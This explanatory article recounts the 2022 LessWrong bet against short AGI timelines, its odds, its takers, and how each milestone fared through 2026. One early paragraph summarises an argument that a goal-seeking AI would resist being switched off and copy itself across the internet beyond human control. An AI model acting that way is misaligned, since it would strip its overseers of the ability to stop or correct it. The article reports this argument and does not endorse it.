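# Barnett and Besiroglu's 2022 bet against short AGI timelines

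## What was offered, at what odds, and who accepted

On 9 April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu posted *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* on LessWrong, a discussion site mostly about rationality and the risks of AI. They offered to bet against anyone who thought that dangerously powerful AI was only a few years away. They listed seven milestones, including a gold medal for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and bet that at most one would occur by 1 January 2026 or, at different odds, by 1 January 2030. Two people accepted. Barnett and Besiroglu both conceded during 2023.

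AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work humans can, though people in this dispute define the threshold differently. A person's "timelines" are their probabilities for when it will arrive, and "short" in April 2022 meant within about three to seven years. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. People who expect a fast takeoff think a fairly minimal system could rewrite its own code and improve itself into a superintelligence, which LessWrong users call "FOOM". Those who expect a slow takeoff think AI will transform the world only once it can automate a wide range of labour. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects, and Epoch AI, a research group that forecasts AI progress, uses the term for systems that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did.

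Besiroglu helped to found Epoch AI in the month of the bet. Before that he had been a researcher at MIT's Future Tech Lab, had led strategy for the forecasting site Metaculus and had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. His group had just published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), a study of the amount of computation used to train 123 notable AI systems. Barnett has worked as a data scientist at Metaculus, according to the recruitment site Welcome to the Jungle, and as a researcher at Epoch AI. So both were professional forecasters of AI, or close to it, and neither was hostile to the technology. Barnett, Besiroglu and Ege Erdil (2025) later announced Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

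### The fire-alarm post

Barnett and Besiroglu were reacting to a LessWrong post from earlier that April, now titled *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). EA is effective altruism, a movement that had made AI risk one of its main causes. The poster thought it more than 30% likely that the world had already entered "crunch time", with three to seven years left before AI systems reached "extremely dangerous levels of capability".

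The post's evidence came from a single week of announcements. It linked to Google's account of PaLM, a very large language model, and to two Twitter threads by robotics researchers. A copy on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?*, also links to DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. The poster inferred from these that a moderate amount of further work might produce an agent capable of long-term decisions. The poster added an older argument that nobody knows how to build a system that pursues goals and also lets people switch it off. Because staying switched on helps with almost any goal, the poster argued, a system with internet access would copy itself widely, and then nobody could stop it. The poster wanted AI experts to hear this quickly and restrictions on computing power to follow.

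Commenters objected more to the call for a fire alarm than to the probability estimate. One, who knew some of the movement's leaders, pointed out that the post contained no plan. Another feared that a successful alarm would mostly produce rushed policy, with badly aimed bans and a transfer of power from researchers to government agencies that effective altruists had no control over. On 10 April the poster retracted the call, describing the post as "rash and ill-conceived". People who cite the retraction often miss that it was partial. The poster stood by the estimate for roughly human-level AGI, but withdrew the demand for a fire alarm and was no longer confident that such an AGI would quickly improve itself beyond control.

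Barnett and Besiroglu had published their offer the evening before. They quoted the 30% claim, called it "strongly overstated", and said they worried that the movement's leaders might do something hasty. They offered to bet up to $1,000.

### The milestones and the odds

The seven milestones, stripped of the detailed rules for judging them, were these:

- A model, or several models combined, scores above 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of 57 subjects. (A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule.)
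- An AI laboratory trains a single model with more than 10^30 FLOP, meaning arithmetic operations, or with hardware that would cost $1 billion at cloud-computing prices.
- A model scores above 90% on MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, without a calculator.
- A model solves more than 80% of the hardest tier of APPS, a benchmark of programming problems, at the first attempt.
- An AI wins a gold medal under the rules of the IMO Grand Challenge, named after the International Mathematical Olympiad.
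- A robot loads a dishwasher, unloads it and stacks the dishes in a cabinet, reliably and at close to human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

The authors would lose if two or more of these occurred by the deadline. One alone, however spectacular, would leave them the winners.

At 1:1 odds for 2026, each side stakes the same sum, so a taker gains on average only if the probability of two or more milestones by that date is above 50%. For 2030, Barnett and Besiroglu asked for 3:1 odds in their own favour, and in the bet they eventually made, they staked $500 against the taker's $1,500. If the probability of two or more milestones by 2030 is *p*, the taker wins $500 with probability *p* and loses $1,500 with probability 1 − *p*. These balance when 500*p* = 1,500(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 75%, so a taker needed to be more than 75% confident.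 Barnett and Besiroglu needed a 25% chance of winning to break even. One commenter wrongly applied that 25% to the milestones, telling them that they had bet against the events being more than 25% likely by 2030.

Those thresholds are less demanding than they sound, because any two of the seven milestones would do. Suppose the milestones were independent and equally likely. A chance of about 23% for each would then give a 50% chance of meeting two or more, and about 34% for each would give 75%. But the milestones were not independent, since four of the seven test how well a model answers written problems and would tend to be met together. If all seven were certain to be met or missed together, a taker would need a 50% or 75% chance on each. The actual requirement lay between these two cases, and nobody in the thread seems to have calculated it.

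A winner of the 2030 bet would gain $500 on $1,500 at risk. This is a modest return of 33% over the roughly 7.7 years from April 2022 to January 2030, or about 3.8% a year.

### A way to settle early

Barnett and Besiroglu offered a procedure for people who did not want to wait eight years to learn whether they had won a few hundred dollars. Besiroglu had described it two weeks earlier, on 25 March, in *Tamay's Shortform* (2022).

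Two people bet on a distant question and agree on a date, say five years away, when each will privately report their current odds to a trusted intermediary, who announces both reports at once. The bettors can then back out of the bet. If they do, the winner is the one whose side the average of the two reports has moved towards, and the payment is proportional to the size of the move. Suppose they bet $500 each at even odds, and five years later report 60% and 80%. The average has risen from 50% to 70%, so the person who bet on the event is ahead. Besiroglu gave no exact formula, but the natural reading is that this person's claim on the $1,000 pot has risen in value from $500 to $700, so the other bettor pays them $200.

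The obvious weakness is that both bettors have a reason to lie, since skewing a report in one's own favour also skews the average. To counter this, Besiroglu proposed compulsory follow-up bets. Each bettor must accept further wagers at the odds they have just reported, or at some function of them, and the stakes must be large enough that losing would hurt. Someone who reports 90% while believing 60% then has to bet at 90%. The cycle repeats until the question resolves or the two settle. For the AI bet, Barnett and Besiroglu proposed two-year contracts.

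A commenter called Dagon thought the idea would fail, because people bet only when they disagree, each side often thinks the other irrational, and neither would have reason to move towards the truth on a question that nothing tests in the meantime. Dagon suggested betting instead on shorter-term events about which the two sides' models of the world differ. Another commenter, MichaelStJules, asked whether bettors would have to accept follow-up wagers on either side of the question, and Besiroglu agreed that they would. MichaelStJules then pointed out that if the opening odds are much closer to one person's real belief than to the other's, the first honest reports will shift the average, and money will change hands although nobody has changed their mind. Besiroglu answered that getting favourable odds pays off in any kind of betting. That is true, but in saying so Besiroglu conceded that onlookers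 could not read an interim payment as a sign of where opinion was heading. The announcement of the two accepted bets gives only stakes and dates, with no mention of interim settlement.

### What readers objected to

Several people noticed that the bet did not contradict the claim it was answering. The fire-alarm poster had given AGI a 30% chance, and they saw no reason for someone with that estimate to accept a bet worth taking only above 75%. Barnett and Besiroglu replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should give the milestones a much higher one. They added that the 2026 bet was at even odds and that the poster had predicted obvious "big changes" within three years. The objector agreed that the milestones were more likely than AGI but denied that their probability had to reach about 70%.

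The objector's arithmetic was right. Suppose someone puts 30% on dangerous AI before 2030 and is certain that two milestones would come first in that case. To reach a 75% chance of two milestones overall, this person must also believe that two milestones have a 64% chance of arriving if dangerous AI does not. Many people could hold the first view and reject the second. The even-odds bet for 2026 was closer to a real test, although its deadline fell less than four years into a window of three to seven years.

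The discussion then turned to whether AGI could arrive before the milestones were met. Barnett and Besiroglu's side replied that it would be baffling if AGI were close while cars still could not drive themselves and robots could not wash dishes. One reader answered that an AGI might become dictator of every country on Earth without being able to do either. The fire-alarm poster explained that a system could be superb at software engineering while its grasp of the physical world stayed near its 2022 level, because driving and handling objects depend on video modelling and control problems that seem to have little to do with symbolic reasoning. In that scenario, the poster thought only the MMLU and APPS milestones were likely, and the two mathematical ones were the only others that were plausible. This argument rules out dishwashing and self-driving as tests of short timelines, but it hardly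 matters for the bet, since MMLU and APPS alone would make two milestones.

As with any bet on catastrophe, the winner might be unable to enjoy the winnings, because powerful AI could have killed everyone or made money meaningless. If a dollar is worth only half as much to the taker in the worlds where the taker wins, the break-even probability rises from 75% to about 86% for the 2030 bet, and from 50% to 67% for the 2026 bet. One reader concluded that a lack of takers would be weak evidence against short timelines unless the odds changed a good deal. One commenter made a weaker objection, calling the 2030 offer a "measly 33% return", worse than an index fund, on money locked up for eight years. The published terms require no deposit, so a taker could have kept the $1,500 invested.

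Commenters more than once suggested a known way round this, which is for the optimist to pay first so that the pessimist can spend the money before the world ends. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer to argue that AI will probably destroy humanity. Under the terms published in Caplan (2017), Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* reports that Caplan later made a bet on the same terms with Greg Colburn, for $250 against $500. In effect the pessimist takes a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation and repays it only if the world survives. A reader of the 2022 thread pointed out that a pessimist who can borrow more cheaply from a bank has no reason to borrow from the optimist.

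Barnett and Besiroglu did not adopt the prepaid form. They pointed to the earlier deadline and to Besiroglu's procedure, but their choice of milestones protected them better, since one would expect to see most of the milestones while money still had its usual uses. The person who took the 2030 bet saw it the same way. When told to ask for payment in advance, this person replied that the aim was to show that the belief was serious, and that the bet was about "frightening progress" towards a takeoff and did not require a takeoff before it ended.

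One critic also complained that the post presented no argument for long timelines and drew support from its authors' calm, unbothered stance. Another saw a large gap between "AGI won't come before 2030" and the conclusion that effective altruists should not raise an alarm. Barnett answered that they had meant the post "as a bet, and only a bet", and that people would make fewer bets if each had to come with hours of written argument. This is a fair defence of betting, but it poorly suits the post as first published, whose title and framing took a position on what the movement's leaders should do. A moderator suggested a plainer title, Barnett and Besiroglu more or less adopted it, and at least two of the critics said that this helped.

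The sharpest criticism was instead that Barnett and Besiroglu had short timelines themselves without noticing. Offering even odds on these feats by 2026 implied that there might be nearly a 50% chance of seeing at least two of them, and one commenter listed what that would mean: expert scores across MMLU, billion-dollar models, and a gold medal at the olympiad. Any of these, achieved honestly 14 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom, would be strong evidence that AGI was not many years off.

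Barnett replied, speaking only for himself, that this followed from a fast-takeoff view, which he did not hold. He saw "a huge gap" between doing well on a few benchmarks and reshaping the economy. AI had been beating benchmarks since 2012, and each time researchers had made a harder one that came slightly closer to measuring general intelligence. The pair had chosen benchmarks as a neutral measure, since even someone who expected AI to have no economic effect before a sudden takeoff would expect the scores to rise first.

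The reply is consistent, but it makes the bet awkward as a rebuttal. If high scores can arrive decades before transformation, Barnett could have lost and still kept his long timelines, even though a win for him and Besiroglu would have counted against short ones. Barnett partly acknowledged the difficulty, writing that good concrete bets about AI timelines are "really damn hard" to devise and inviting critics to suggest better ones.

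### The takers

Two bets went ahead, which together used up the $1,000. Tomás B. took the even-odds bet for 2026, with $500 on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the bet for 2030, putting up $1,500 against Barnett and Besiroglu's $500. Helm-Burger had left industry, where he worked as a machine-learning engineer, to research AI safety. Later, in *A bet for Samo Burja*, he offered 10:1 odds, $1,000 against $100, that AGI would arrive within five years. Tomás B. sounded less sure, saying that being the only person to take the 2026 side should perhaps give him pause, "but still I foolishly think I will win".

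Others showed interest, but no bet resulted. The fire-alarm poster, who called the offer constructive, wrote in the same comment, "I think I'll take you up on the 2026 version", but Barnett and Besiroglu's announcement lists no such wager. Another person offered to take the 2030 bet on condition that a deliberate slowdown by the major laboratories would void it. A third asked whether the money was already taken. One reader who worked with robots sided with Barnett and Besiroglu, predicting that none of the seven items on the list would happen by 2026 and only the billion-dollar training run by 2030, but turned down an invitation to bet on it.

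When Barnett announced the two bets, he said he personally expected to lose the one for 2030, with a probability above 50%, but had taken it because it still had positive expected value. He and Besiroglu were risking $500 to win $1,500, so they would come out ahead on average if their chance of winning was above 25%. At a 40% chance, for example, they would gain an average of $300, even though they would lose more often than they won.

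## The test-score and mathematics milestones and how they turned out

Four of the seven milestones involved solving written problems: the MATH, MMLU and APPS benchmarks, and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). AI systems met the MATH and IMO milestones before the end of 2025. The verdict on MMLU and APPS is "not established" because the published scores do not show whether AI systems met those milestones under the bet's rules.

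Those rules excluded any benchmark result that involved cheating. Barnett and Besiroglu counted it as cheating if the testers had departed from the rules in the original benchmark paper, or if the model's training data had included some of the test questions.

### MATH

A single model or several combined could meet the 90% threshold on MATH, provided a public document reported the average score. The benchmark has 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 5,000 of them reserved for testing, with difficulty levels from 1 to 5. The ban on calculators also covered running code, which can make some problems much easier. In the AIME, one of the competitions, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a short program can often try them all. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, barred tools from their own tests because they found that brute-force programs solved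 many of the problems trivially.

In April 2022 the best published score was 6.9%, which made 90% seem far off. Barnett later noticed that this score came from a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and that the researchers had not fine-tuned anything larger. The score was therefore a poor measure of what the best models of 2022 could do. That June, Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, scored just over 50%. By March 2023, after reading the problems, Barnett estimated that about 80% of them were "simple plug-and-chug" exercises and that a score above 90% required only basic competence at competition mathematics. On that estimate, a model that solves all the routine problems needs to solve only half of the others to reach 90%.

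Google reported the first score above that line in May 2024, in an expanded edition of its technical report on Gemini 1.5. Synthedia's *Google Gemini 1.5 and Flash LLMs Show Significant Advances Hidden in Research* notes that Google doubled the report's length within weeks and drew little attention to the new material, which described a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro specialised for mathematics and given extra computing time for each problem. Zafar, in *Google’s Special Secret A.I. Model Is Likely To Beat You*, quotes scores of 80.6% from a single solution and 91.1% when the system produced 256 solutions and selected one. The higher score could count because the MATH criterion, unlike the one for APPS, did not require a single attempt. But neither Zafar nor Synthedia mentions whether the model could run code, an ability that would disqualify it.

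A safer date is 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 scored 94.8% on MATH with one attempt per problem. Barnett also wrote a public forecasting question about this benchmark, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), which resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025.

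The bet was on the whole benchmark, however, and from o1 onwards OpenAI used a subset of 500 problems, according to a footnote in *simple-evals*, its public collection of test code and scores. This makes little difference. If the 500 are a fair sample, the standard error on a score of 94.8% is about one percentage point, so 90% is nearly five standard errors lower. Epoch AI also tests models on all 1,324 of the hardest problems in the test set, as *MATH Level 5* explains. Its page for *Gemini 2.0 Pro* lists a score of 95% on them for an OpenAI model dated 17 December 2024. To average 90% or less over the full 5,000, that model would have to do worse on the easier problems, getting only about 88% of them right, which would be strange.

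The independent tester Vals AI gave o1 a lower score. On its *MATH 500* leaderboard, o1 has 90.4%, two problems above the 90% threshold. Later models passed by a wider margin, with GPT-5 reaching 96.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 96.4%, both before the bet's first deadline. Vals AI then stopped running the test on new models because scores had levelled off near the top. In one of the worked answers it published, a model gets the problem wrong because it adds 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031 and gets 8.

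A more serious doubt is whether the models had already seen the problems, because MATH has been public since 2021. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for memorisation by giving models the first 60% of the text of each problem in the 500-problem subset and asking for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Chinese open-weight model, reproduced the missing text word for word for 54.6% of the problems and correctly answered 53.6% of them from the partial text. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen reproduced none of the missing text on a benchmark published after it was trained. Under the bet's cheating rule, Qwen's MATH scores should be thrown out.

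That may not hold for OpenAI's models, and Huang and colleagues tested one of them more directly. They took 279 of the hardest problems and wrote two variants of each. The simple variant can be solved by the same method but has a different answer, so a model that had only memorised the original answer would get it wrong. The hard variant looks similar but needs a different method. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten were sitting in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three give presentations in a fixed order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must still be in consecutive seats, but the second presenter must also be in the middle, which happens in a third of those cases, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes still answered 1/12.

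Without tools, o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, scored 94% on the originals, 95% on the simple variants and 78% on the hard ones. So it had not memorised the answers, although it may have relied on familiar methods. The score fell to 78% partly because the hard variants require more mathematics. From a sample of 20 errors, Huang and colleagues estimated that about 40% of o1-mini's mistakes came from applying a remembered technique where it no longer fitted.

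It is reasonable to conclude that o1 met the milestone in September 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that its training data contained no test problems, so a strict reading of the cheating rule could disqualify its score. But that reading would also exclude nearly every model trained on the open web, which Barnett and Besiroglu are unlikely to have intended.

### The olympiad

For the gold medal, Barnett and Besiroglu adopted criteria the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had published earlier that year in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). An AI built before the contest had to earn a gold medal under the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge. The Grand Challenge also required the system to be open-source before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky had called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle", and Barnett and Besiroglu dropped it too. They added that the questions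 must clearly not have been in the training data, which is easy to satisfy because the contest sets new problems every year.

In April 2022 no AI system was close to a medal, and Christiano wrote that there was almost no trend to extrapolate. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano put only 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem. He expected an AI gold to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

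In March 2023 Barnett wrote that Christiano might have exaggerated the difficulty, and credited the point to Daniel Paleka. A former olympiad silver medallist who had served on the jury of a harder contest made the case in a comment under Christiano's post. Contestants face six problems worth seven points each. Most olympiad geometry problems can be solved with algebraic methods that are too laborious for a person but not for a computer, and some problems in algebra and number theory also suit special-purpose programs. The commenter thought that in a favourable year such as 2015, a specialised system might score 35 points without being anywhere near able to solve the sixth problem.

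In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, a silver-medal score one point short of gold, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024). They solved a geometry problem in 19 seconds but could not solve the two combinatorics problems. A gold-medal score still would not have settled the bet, because some of the solutions took up to three days, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

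The olympiad takes place once a year, so July 2025 was the last chance before the first deadline. OpenAI announced a gold-medal score on 19 July, and Google DeepMind followed on 21 July. Both had solved five of the six problems, for 35 points. Three former medallists graded OpenAI's solutions, while the olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's. The Decoder reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini system had the same problems and time limits as the human contestants, and the programmer Simon Willison noted that neither company's system had used tools or the internet. In 2022 the commenter had imagined a kit of special-purpose solvers reaching this score, but general language models reached it, writing their proofs in ordinary language.

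Google DeepMind (2025) gave its system a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints on approaching olympiad questions. The criteria don't forbid such help, and human contestants also prepare from past problems. Waiving the open-source rule mattered much more, since neither company had released its system and neither result would have counted under the original Grand Challenge. One reader of Christiano's post at first thought that OpenAI's announcement did not yet meet the standard. According to a later comment there, a prediction market on the question resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming".

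Christiano's other forecast held up in 2025, when no AI solved problem 6, the one his rule would usually treat as the hardest. But at the 2026 olympiad in Shanghai, several AI systems scored a perfect 42, according to Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI forecasting.

### MMLU

The MMLU milestone, a score above 80% in every subject, sounds like the easiest of the four. In April 2022 PaLM, one of the models that had prompted the fire-alarm post, had the best average, about 69%. By March 2023 Barnett expected scores above 90% within a few years. He added that random guessing among four options gives 25%, so 80% would not show great competence in any subject. Another commenter disagreed, pointing out that ordinary people score about 35% and experts about 90%.

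Barnett was right about the trend in the average score, but the bet depended on the score in the worst subject. OpenAI lists an average of 93.3% for o3, its strongest model in *simple-evals*. A model that scored 94% in 56 subjects and 60% in the last would average 93.4%. In its announcement of o1, OpenAI reported that the model beat its predecessor in 54 of the 57 subjects, but showed individual results for only seven.

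Virology is an especially awkward subject. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 of the benchmark's questions, 100 from each subject. They estimated that 6.5% of all MMLU questions contain errors, but 57 of the 100 virology questions were faulty. Some were unclear, and a few had more than one correct answer. For 33 of them (30 by another count in the same paper), the answer key was wrong, perhaps because someone had extracted the questions badly from a textbook.

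A model that answers every virology question correctly will lose marks on those 33 questions, because the answer key is wrong. It can score at most 67%, even with full marks on everything else, including the unclear questions. To exceed 80%, it would have to give the key's wrong answer on at least 14 of the 33. The cap is estimated from a sample, with a standard error of about five percentage points, but this sample would be unlikely if the true cap were above 80%.

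The results fit this closely. Gema and colleagues looked at ten leading models from 2023 and 2024, and none scored above 60% in virology. On the sound questions alone, all ten scored between 86% and 93%.

The models of 2024 would have missed the milestone even on a test without faulty questions. The best score was 65% in college chemistry and 75% in professional law, and removing the faulty questions raised the best scores to only 76% and 77%. Later models may well have closed that gap, but we can't tell from an overall average.

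Barnett and Besiroglu had unknowingly chosen a milestone that a knowledgeable model would probably fail without cheating. A model could learn the key's mistakes by seeing the test questions and their official answers in training, but the bet counted that as cheating. A virology score above 80% would therefore itself be a reason for suspicion. Gema and colleagues saw possible evidence of memorisation elsewhere in MMLU, in professional law and formal logic, where models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones.

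### APPS

The APPS milestone counted a problem as solved only if the model's first program passed every test case, which ruled out generating many programs and counting the best one. The bet required a score of 80% on the hardest tier, where published scores in early 2022 were below 10%.

APPS has the opposite flaw to MMLU's virology questions. Its weak tests make a high score easier to get, which worked against Barnett and Besiroglu. Each test case pairs an input with the output a correct program should give. If the cases are too few or too easy, a program can pass them all and still fail on other inputs. Barnett wrote in March 2023 that DeepMind's paper on AlphaCode, its system for competitive programming, had shown this could happen on APPS, and that he had missed it when drafting the bet. The paper had come out two months before the offer.

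It is not established whether any model met the APPS milestone. Developers moved on to other programming tests, whose results can't be converted into APPS scores. OpenAI's o1 announcement reported that a version of o1 with further training in programming did better than 93% of human competitors in simulated contests from the website Codeforces, with ten submissions allowed per problem. The same version scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, around the middle of the field, with 50 submissions per problem. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions, the score rose to 362, above the gold-medal threshold. Because scores depend so heavily on the number of submissions, contest results are a poor measure of first-attempt accuracy. o4-mini reached 99.3% on HumanEval, the coding test in *simple-evals*, but its exercises are much easier.

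Models that score 42 out of 42 at the mathematical olympiad could very probably reach 80% on APPS. But the bet required a public document with the score, and by the time models were good enough, developers had little reason to publish one.

### The date of the loss

The fire-alarm poster thought the MMLU and APPS milestones were more likely to be met than the two mathematical ones. The opposite happened, largely because the mathematical results remained worth announcing and had clear scoring rules.

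OpenAI's o1 met the MATH milestone on 12 September 2024. Google DeepMind's officially graded gold medal met a second milestone on 21 July 2025, and only two were needed. Someone who rejects every MATH score as contaminated would have to find another milestone on the list that had been met. On the ordinary reading, Barnett and Besiroglu would have lost both the 2026 and 2030 bets by 21 July 2025 at the latest, a little over five months before the 2026 bet's deadline.

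## The training-cost, dishwashing and self-driving milestones and how they turned out

The verdict on each of the other three milestones is "not established", both for 1 January 2026 and for late 2026.

### The billion-dollar training run

A training run would meet this milestone if it used 10^30 FLOP or cost $1 billion at cloud prices, regardless of what the laboratory paid. Under Barnett and Besiroglu's method for settling disputes over cost, the bettors would estimate the run's FLOP, identify a processor that could have done the work, and price its time at the lowest current rate from Google, Microsoft or Amazon. Current prices would understate the cost of an older run, so for runs completed more than two years earlier they would assume that prices had fallen by 30% a year, or more if a credible estimate showed a faster fall. They would then convert the total into 2022 dollars, a detail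 that Barnett later called careless.

Before 2026, the largest training run with a public estimate was for Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $490 million at rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. A second method, based on the cost of owning and powering the chips, gives the same figure. The run was less than two years old at the first deadline, so the adjustment for falling prices does not apply. US consumer prices rose by about 10% between 2022 and mid-2025, so adjusting for inflation raises the threshold to about $1.1 billion, more than twice the estimated cost of the Grok 4 run.

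This calculation doesn't exactly match the bet's, because Epoch AI does not name the companies that charged those prices. For 246 million hours to cost $1.1 billion, the cheapest of Google, Microsoft and Amazon would have to charge about $4.50 an hour, and large cloud companies often charge more than small ones.

The number of hours is uncertain too, since xAI's public statements were vague. Epoch AI converts FLOP into hours by dividing by the chip's peak speed, 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, and by the fraction of that speed a real run achieves. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the chips would have had to average 57% of peak speed for the run to take 246 million hours. At the more usual assumption of 40%, the run would need 351 million hours, and a price of about $3.10 an hour would be enough to meet the milestone. Grok 4 probably fell short, but a dispute under the bet's rules could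 have been close.

Estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, are even less precise. Epoch AI estimates that training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour. The low ends of these ranges give a cost of $130 million, and the high ends give nearly $1.2 billion. A middle value is about $390 million, and the run would pass the threshold only if all three numbers were near the top of their ranges. In a separate list of large models, Epoch AI estimates from benchmark scores that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which would cost only about $63 million at Grok 4's cost per FLOP.

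The 10^30 threshold was much further away. Grok 4 fell short of it by a factor of 2,000, and at Grok 4's cost per operation a run of that size would cost about $1 trillion, so only the $1 billion test mattered in practice. Epoch AI estimates that the training computation of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of fourfold to sixfold. If computation grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach 10^30 in the spring of 2030, just after the second deadline. At sixfold growth, it would get there in late 2029.

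In March 2023 Barnett wrote that he and Besiroglu would "easily" lose this milestone if training computation kept doubling every six months for another 3.5 years. Besiroglu's own group had reported that rate shortly before the bet. PaLM, from April 2022, used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, computation would double about 7.5 times before January 2026, a 180-fold increase to 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The trend held, with Grok 4 almost exactly on it, but the largest known run still cost only about half a billion dollars.

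Falling computing prices account for the difference. The bet assumed that computing gets 30% cheaper every year, which would cut its price to about a quarter after 3.7 years. Without that fall, the training run at the end of the PaLM line would have cost around $1.7 billion.

Barnett's remark is more accurate if the starting point is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, the month he was writing. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Another 3.5 years of doubling would bring that to 2.7 × 10^27, or about $2.6 billion at Grok 4's rate, but not until September 2026. By the first deadline, the same trend gives about 10^27 FLOP and $1 billion, slightly under the inflation-adjusted threshold.

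### Why a supercomputer does not count

That same month a reader told Barnett that he might soon lose, because the British government was planning to spend £900 million on a supercomputer. Barnett replied that the money had to be spent on a single training run. The short version of the milestone, which referred to "hardware that would cost $1bn", could be read as meaning the cost of the whole machine. But the detailed terms were based on the cost of the computation in one run, so a $2 billion machine that trains ten models would not necessarily qualify.

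The distinction became more important as data centers grew. By December 2025 the largest could complete more than 20 GPT-4-sized training runs a month, according to *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). By September 2026 the largest site known to Epoch AI, Amazon and Anthropic's data center in New Carlisle, had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and had cost $35 billion. Renting that much computing power at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $34 million a day. A laboratory could therefore have met the milestone by using the whole site to train one model for about five weeks.

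Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies putting a great deal of computation into experiments to find better training recipes before they commit to a long run. The bet's rules don't count the cost of those experiments, however high the total. Grok 4 was very large but not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

### The runs of 2026

In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) whether anyone would complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. A year later, OpenAI had come close. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 calculations for GPT-6 Astra.

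Anthropic appears to have used far less. In December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on how well its models predict text before the later stages of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took less than 10^26 FLOP. He credited rapid progress in algorithms. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure includes the later stages of training.

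In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more. Nesov also guessed that a bigger model, whose training Anthropic had put off until January 2027, would take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

| Training run | FLOP | Factor short of 10^30 | Cost at Grok 4's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | under 10^26 | over 10,000 | under $100 million |
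| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 2,000 | $490 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | nearly 10^27 | just over 1,000 | nearly $1 billion |
| Anthropic's delayed model (Nesov's guess) | 1.5 × 10^27 | about 670 | $1.5 billion |

Newer chips do more work per dollar than H100s, so the cost estimates for 2026 and 2027 are probably too high. GPT-6 Astra is close enough to the threshold that whether it meets the milestone depends on the chip, price and efficiency assumed. If Nesov's guess is roughly right, someone will probably meet this milestone well before 2030.

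### The dishwashing robot

To meet the dishwashing milestone, a robot had to finish in less than 120% of the average human time, which the bettors would take from a time study on a blog. Its error rate had to be below 1% across full tests of loading and unloading, and any action with a reasonable chance of breaking a dish counted as an error. The dishes had to start in natural positions, and the robot could not simply follow pre-programmed movements. A video or report was admissible only if it gave the malfunction rate and let readers calculate how long the robot took to remove and stack at least ten dishes.

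Barnett and Besiroglu did not specify a number of tests, but a developer would need about 300 in a row without a failure to show, with the usual 95% confidence, that a robot's error rate is below 1%. A robot that fails one test in 100 still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row. At ten dishes a test, 300 tests would take 3,000 dishes, or about ten months' work in a home that runs its dishwasher every day.

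Readers noticed the problem at once. One could not imagine anyone filming all those reliability tests within three and a half years. Another thought the best AI researchers might one day be able to program such a robot in a weekend but never bother, or avoid it because a photograph of a robot holding a large knife would be bad publicity. The same reader imagined a machine too big for a kitchen that would sort dishes with vibrating trays, an electromagnet and a wind tunnel, and have enough foam padding to prevent breakage. The terms didn't clearly exclude such a machine.

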